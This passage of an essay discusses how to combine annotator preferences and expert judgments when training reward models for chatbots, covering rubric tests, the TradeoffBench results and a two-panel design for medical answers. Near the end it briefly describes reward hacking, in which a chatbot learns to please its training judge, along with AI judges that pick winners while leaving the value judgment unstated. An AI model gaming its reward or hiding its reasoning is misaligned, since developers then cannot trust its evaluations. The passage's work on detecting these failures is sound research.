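| P | 9 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| R | 4 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |

If the minimum accuracy were 6, the developer would give P to the first group and Q to the second. Average liking would be 8.25, compared with 7.5 if everyone got Q, and the first group would also get a more accurate answer.

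The developer may not know who belongs to which group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a small set of reward models to reproduce how annotators split. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. A small set can be enough. If a developer could exactly copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, one per model, the squared error in these shares would average at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, that limit is 0.01, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

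This method doesn't require records of who cast which vote, but its reward models may not correspond to real groups of people. If half of all annotators prefer short answers and half prefer formal ones, the totals don't show whether these are the same people. The developer could show users an answer from each model, pick the model that best fits a user's stated preference, or choose one at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice could add variety to stories but would be hard to justify for medical advice. The paper also favours a small set of models because extreme personalisation could create echo chambers.

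### Who sets the weights or the minimum

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for using annotators' judgments. Annotators can apply the developer's standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they can have the authority to decide because they represent the wider population.

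The right role depends on the question. Coyne would normally let developers choose a chatbot's tone, ask a community what it finds offensive, and rely on people with relevant knowledge to check a medication dose. For political controversies, Coyne recommends a representative group with real power to decide. Deciding how to weigh conflicting values also requires choosing a role. A physician may know whether an answer is accurate, but that doesn't settle whether accuracy should count twice as much as readability.

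The argument for giving experts more authority is strongest where users can't see an error or where a bad answer could hurt someone else. A patient who likes R hasn't knowingly accepted its mistakes. Wineanorak's *Personal preferences versus professional evaluation* defends expert judgment about wine for a different reason, which is that a colleague can point out a fault a professional judge has missed, but nobody can tell a drinker that their own preference is wrong. The article therefore opposes competitions judged by consumers. It also says that skilled judges should produce similar rankings, but Hodgson's repeated samples make that doubtful.

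Users have a claim to decide because they live with the results. One patient may accept a less complete answer they can understand, while another wants every detail, and neither is making a medical mistake. Experts also disagree about values, as the psychiatrists did about safety and keeping a patient engaged. Coyne warns that leaving decisions to a few developers risks elitism and paternalism, and the same objection applies to leaving them to a few physicians.

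A reasonable compromise would be for experts to measure accuracy and explain the likely harm at each possible minimum level of accuracy. A representative group of patients could then help choose the minimum, and individual users could choose among the answers that meet it. The developer should still be responsible for the result. Coyne warns against claiming that annotators made a decision when the company selected annotators who agreed with it or overruled those who didn't.

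These roles also affect how a developer should check the data. If raters disagree about a medication dose, someone is probably wrong, so more rater training or a better definition may help. Disagreement about whether an answer is pleasant may only reflect different tastes. Filtering out disagreement, as HelpSteer2 did, therefore makes more sense for accuracy than for preference.

### When a rubric doesn't determine a winner

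Many rubrics list criteria without explaining how to resolve conflicts between them. In the paper that also audited MultiPref, Pan and colleagues propose a test for whether a rubric determines a winner. The people with a stake in the decision first state which weightings of the criteria they would permit. The rubric determines a winner only if the same answer wins under every permitted weighting.

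In the example, Q's lead over P is 2.5 − 4.5w, and its lead over R is 4w − 1. Both leads are linear in w, so checking the two ends of the permitted range is enough.

| Permitted weight on accuracy | Q's lead over P | Q's lead over R | Supported winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 1.15 | 0.2 to 1.0 | Q |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 | None |

People who disagree about the weights can still agree on Q if all their weights fall between 0.3 and 0.5. If some want 0.2 and others 0.6, the rubric doesn't determine a winner. A judge who picks one anyway has added a value judgment, which Pan and colleagues want the judge to state openly.

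TradeoffBench tests whether AI judges recognise when each of two answers beats the other on at least one criterion. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. Each answer passes or fails five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. In 1,345 pairs, each answer wins on at least one criterion. The judges received the correct pass or fail results for every criterion, and instructions to declare no winner in these conflicts and not to count which answer won more criteria.

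Six models with downloadable weights, running without step-by-step reasoning, still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. They made no mistakes when one answer was at least as good on every criterion or when the two were equal, so they could follow the simpler parts of the rule. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer after the order of the answers was swapped. In all of them it chose the answer that had won more criteria, which the instructions had forbidden.

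Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. In a separate test of every combination of results on the five criteria, three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. GPT-6.1-sol, a more capable OpenAI model, read the answers themselves. When the prompt stated the rule, it never picked a winner in 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. When the prompt left the trade-off open, it picked a winner in 176 of the 400 (44%), and in 119 of those it didn't mention the value judgment behind its choice.

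A judge can sensibly pick a winner even without a stated rule, since most people would rather have a correct answer than one that includes a required word. But the developer needs to know that the judge made that choice. TradeoffBench uses artificial tasks, so its figures don't show how often real rubrics fail to determine a winner.

Pan and colleagues also applied their test to HUMAINE, in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and named an overall winner. They first used the strict rule from the MultiPref audit, under which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule produced a winner in 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Among those where the person also chose an overall winner, the two results differed in 0.9% of cases.

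They then required each criterion to have a weight between 0.20 and 0.40. An answer that wins three criteria and loses one now counts as the winner, because its three wins weigh at least 0.60 and its loss at most 0.40. This added 756 winners and raised coverage by 2.5 percentage points. The new winners were less reliable than the earlier ones, but only 3.9% contradicted the person's own choice.

Stakeholders can also choose limits that protect one criterion. Another version allowed trust, ethics and safety a weight of up to 0.55, so an answer that lost on that criterion had no supported win even if it won on the other three. This version covered 0.8 percentage points fewer comparisons than the one with equal limits and made 14 fewer errors. It only withholds the verdict rather than rejecting the answer, so a firm minimum for safety or accuracy would need a separate rule.

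The error rates in HUMAINE are probably low because each person supplied both the criterion scores and the overall choice. In MultiPref, using other people's scores raised the error rate to almost 30%, so a developer who combines expert scores with lay preferences should expect more disagreement.

If stakeholders can't put their priorities into numbers, a developer could try to infer the limits from their choices. Pan and colleagues did this for 80 MultiPref raters, using up to four of each rater's earlier choices where the criteria conflicted. For two raters, no set of weights fit their choices. For the others, the inferred limits helped decide 110 more comparisons, but the result contradicted the rater's preference in 16 of the 106 where the rater had one (15%). A few choices per rater seem to provide too little information, at least with criteria as broad as MultiPref's.

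### A design with two panels

The sensory approach suggests collecting the two kinds of judgment separately, on the same answers. The design below is an inference, and none of the studies here has tested all of it. The closest is the small study by Afolabi and colleagues, in which physicians and laypeople rated the same medical answers without knowing which model wrote them, so the researchers could correlate the two groups' average scores answer by answer. But the physicians had no panel-style calibration, the laypeople gave no overall preference, and nobody used the results to train a model.

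A developer could start with 20 common medical questions and write eight answers to each. The answers should vary in accuracy, completeness, detail and warmth as independently as possible. If every accurate answer is also long, a regression can't separate the effects of accuracy and length. Some answers should contain planted errors or omissions, so the developer knows what the experts ought to find.

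About ten panelists would learn to score visible attributes such as detail and warmth, using reference answers that illustrate points on each scale. Physicians would score accuracy and completeness after practising on answers with known faults. Both groups would score some answers twice to check their consistency, and neither would report which answer they liked. The physicians should check claims against the original sources, because a citation alone might persuade them.

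A separate group of 600 patients would rate only how much they liked each answer. If every patient rated all the answers to two of the questions, each answer would get 60 ratings, the minimum that ISO recommends for a liking test. Looking for segments would take more patients, since each segment also needs about 60. Some patients would rate the answers again after learning what the physicians had found, and some who had acted on the advice would do so after a few weeks. The repeat ratings would help show whether patients had missed an error, hadn't minded it or had changed their minds later.

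The developer would then fit the preference map to 15 of the questions and predict liking for the answers to the other five. Holding out whole questions is a harder test than holding out a few answers to each, and it is closer to real use, where a chatbot faces new questions. If the predictions fail, the panel may have missed an important attribute, or the ideal level of detail may vary between questions. The developer would also set the minimum accuracy and the permitted weights before seeing which model they favoured, and send any pair to human reviewers if the evidence didn't support a winner.

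A map that passes this test can still fail after training, because the chatbot may learn to write answers unlike any that people rated. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the damage appeared only on criteria that training hadn't used. The developer should therefore leave a few of the panel's attributes out of the reward and check whether the chatbot's scores on them get worse.

AI judges can provide early warnings between rounds of human testing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) pauses training every 20 steps to grade new answers with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores increasingly exceed the stronger judge's, the chatbot is probably learning to score well with the training judge specifically. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three judges from different companies and counts a criterion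 as met only if all three agree. On medical and scientific answers, each judge matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other.

These judges need to be checked on each attribute separately, because they can pick the right winner for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared AI judges' explanations with those of human annotators. When the judges chose the same winner as the annotators, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed explanation 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34%. The test may be too strict, since it can mark down a valid reason that the human annotator didn't mention. Still, a judge that picks the right winner may give unreliable accuracy scores.

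The final check needs human raters. The calibrated panel and the physicians would score a sample of the trained chatbot's answers, and patients who hadn't taken part before would rate how much they liked those answers. If the patients like the answers less than the map predicted, or the physicians find more errors than before, the developer should add the new ratings to the data and refit the map before training any further.
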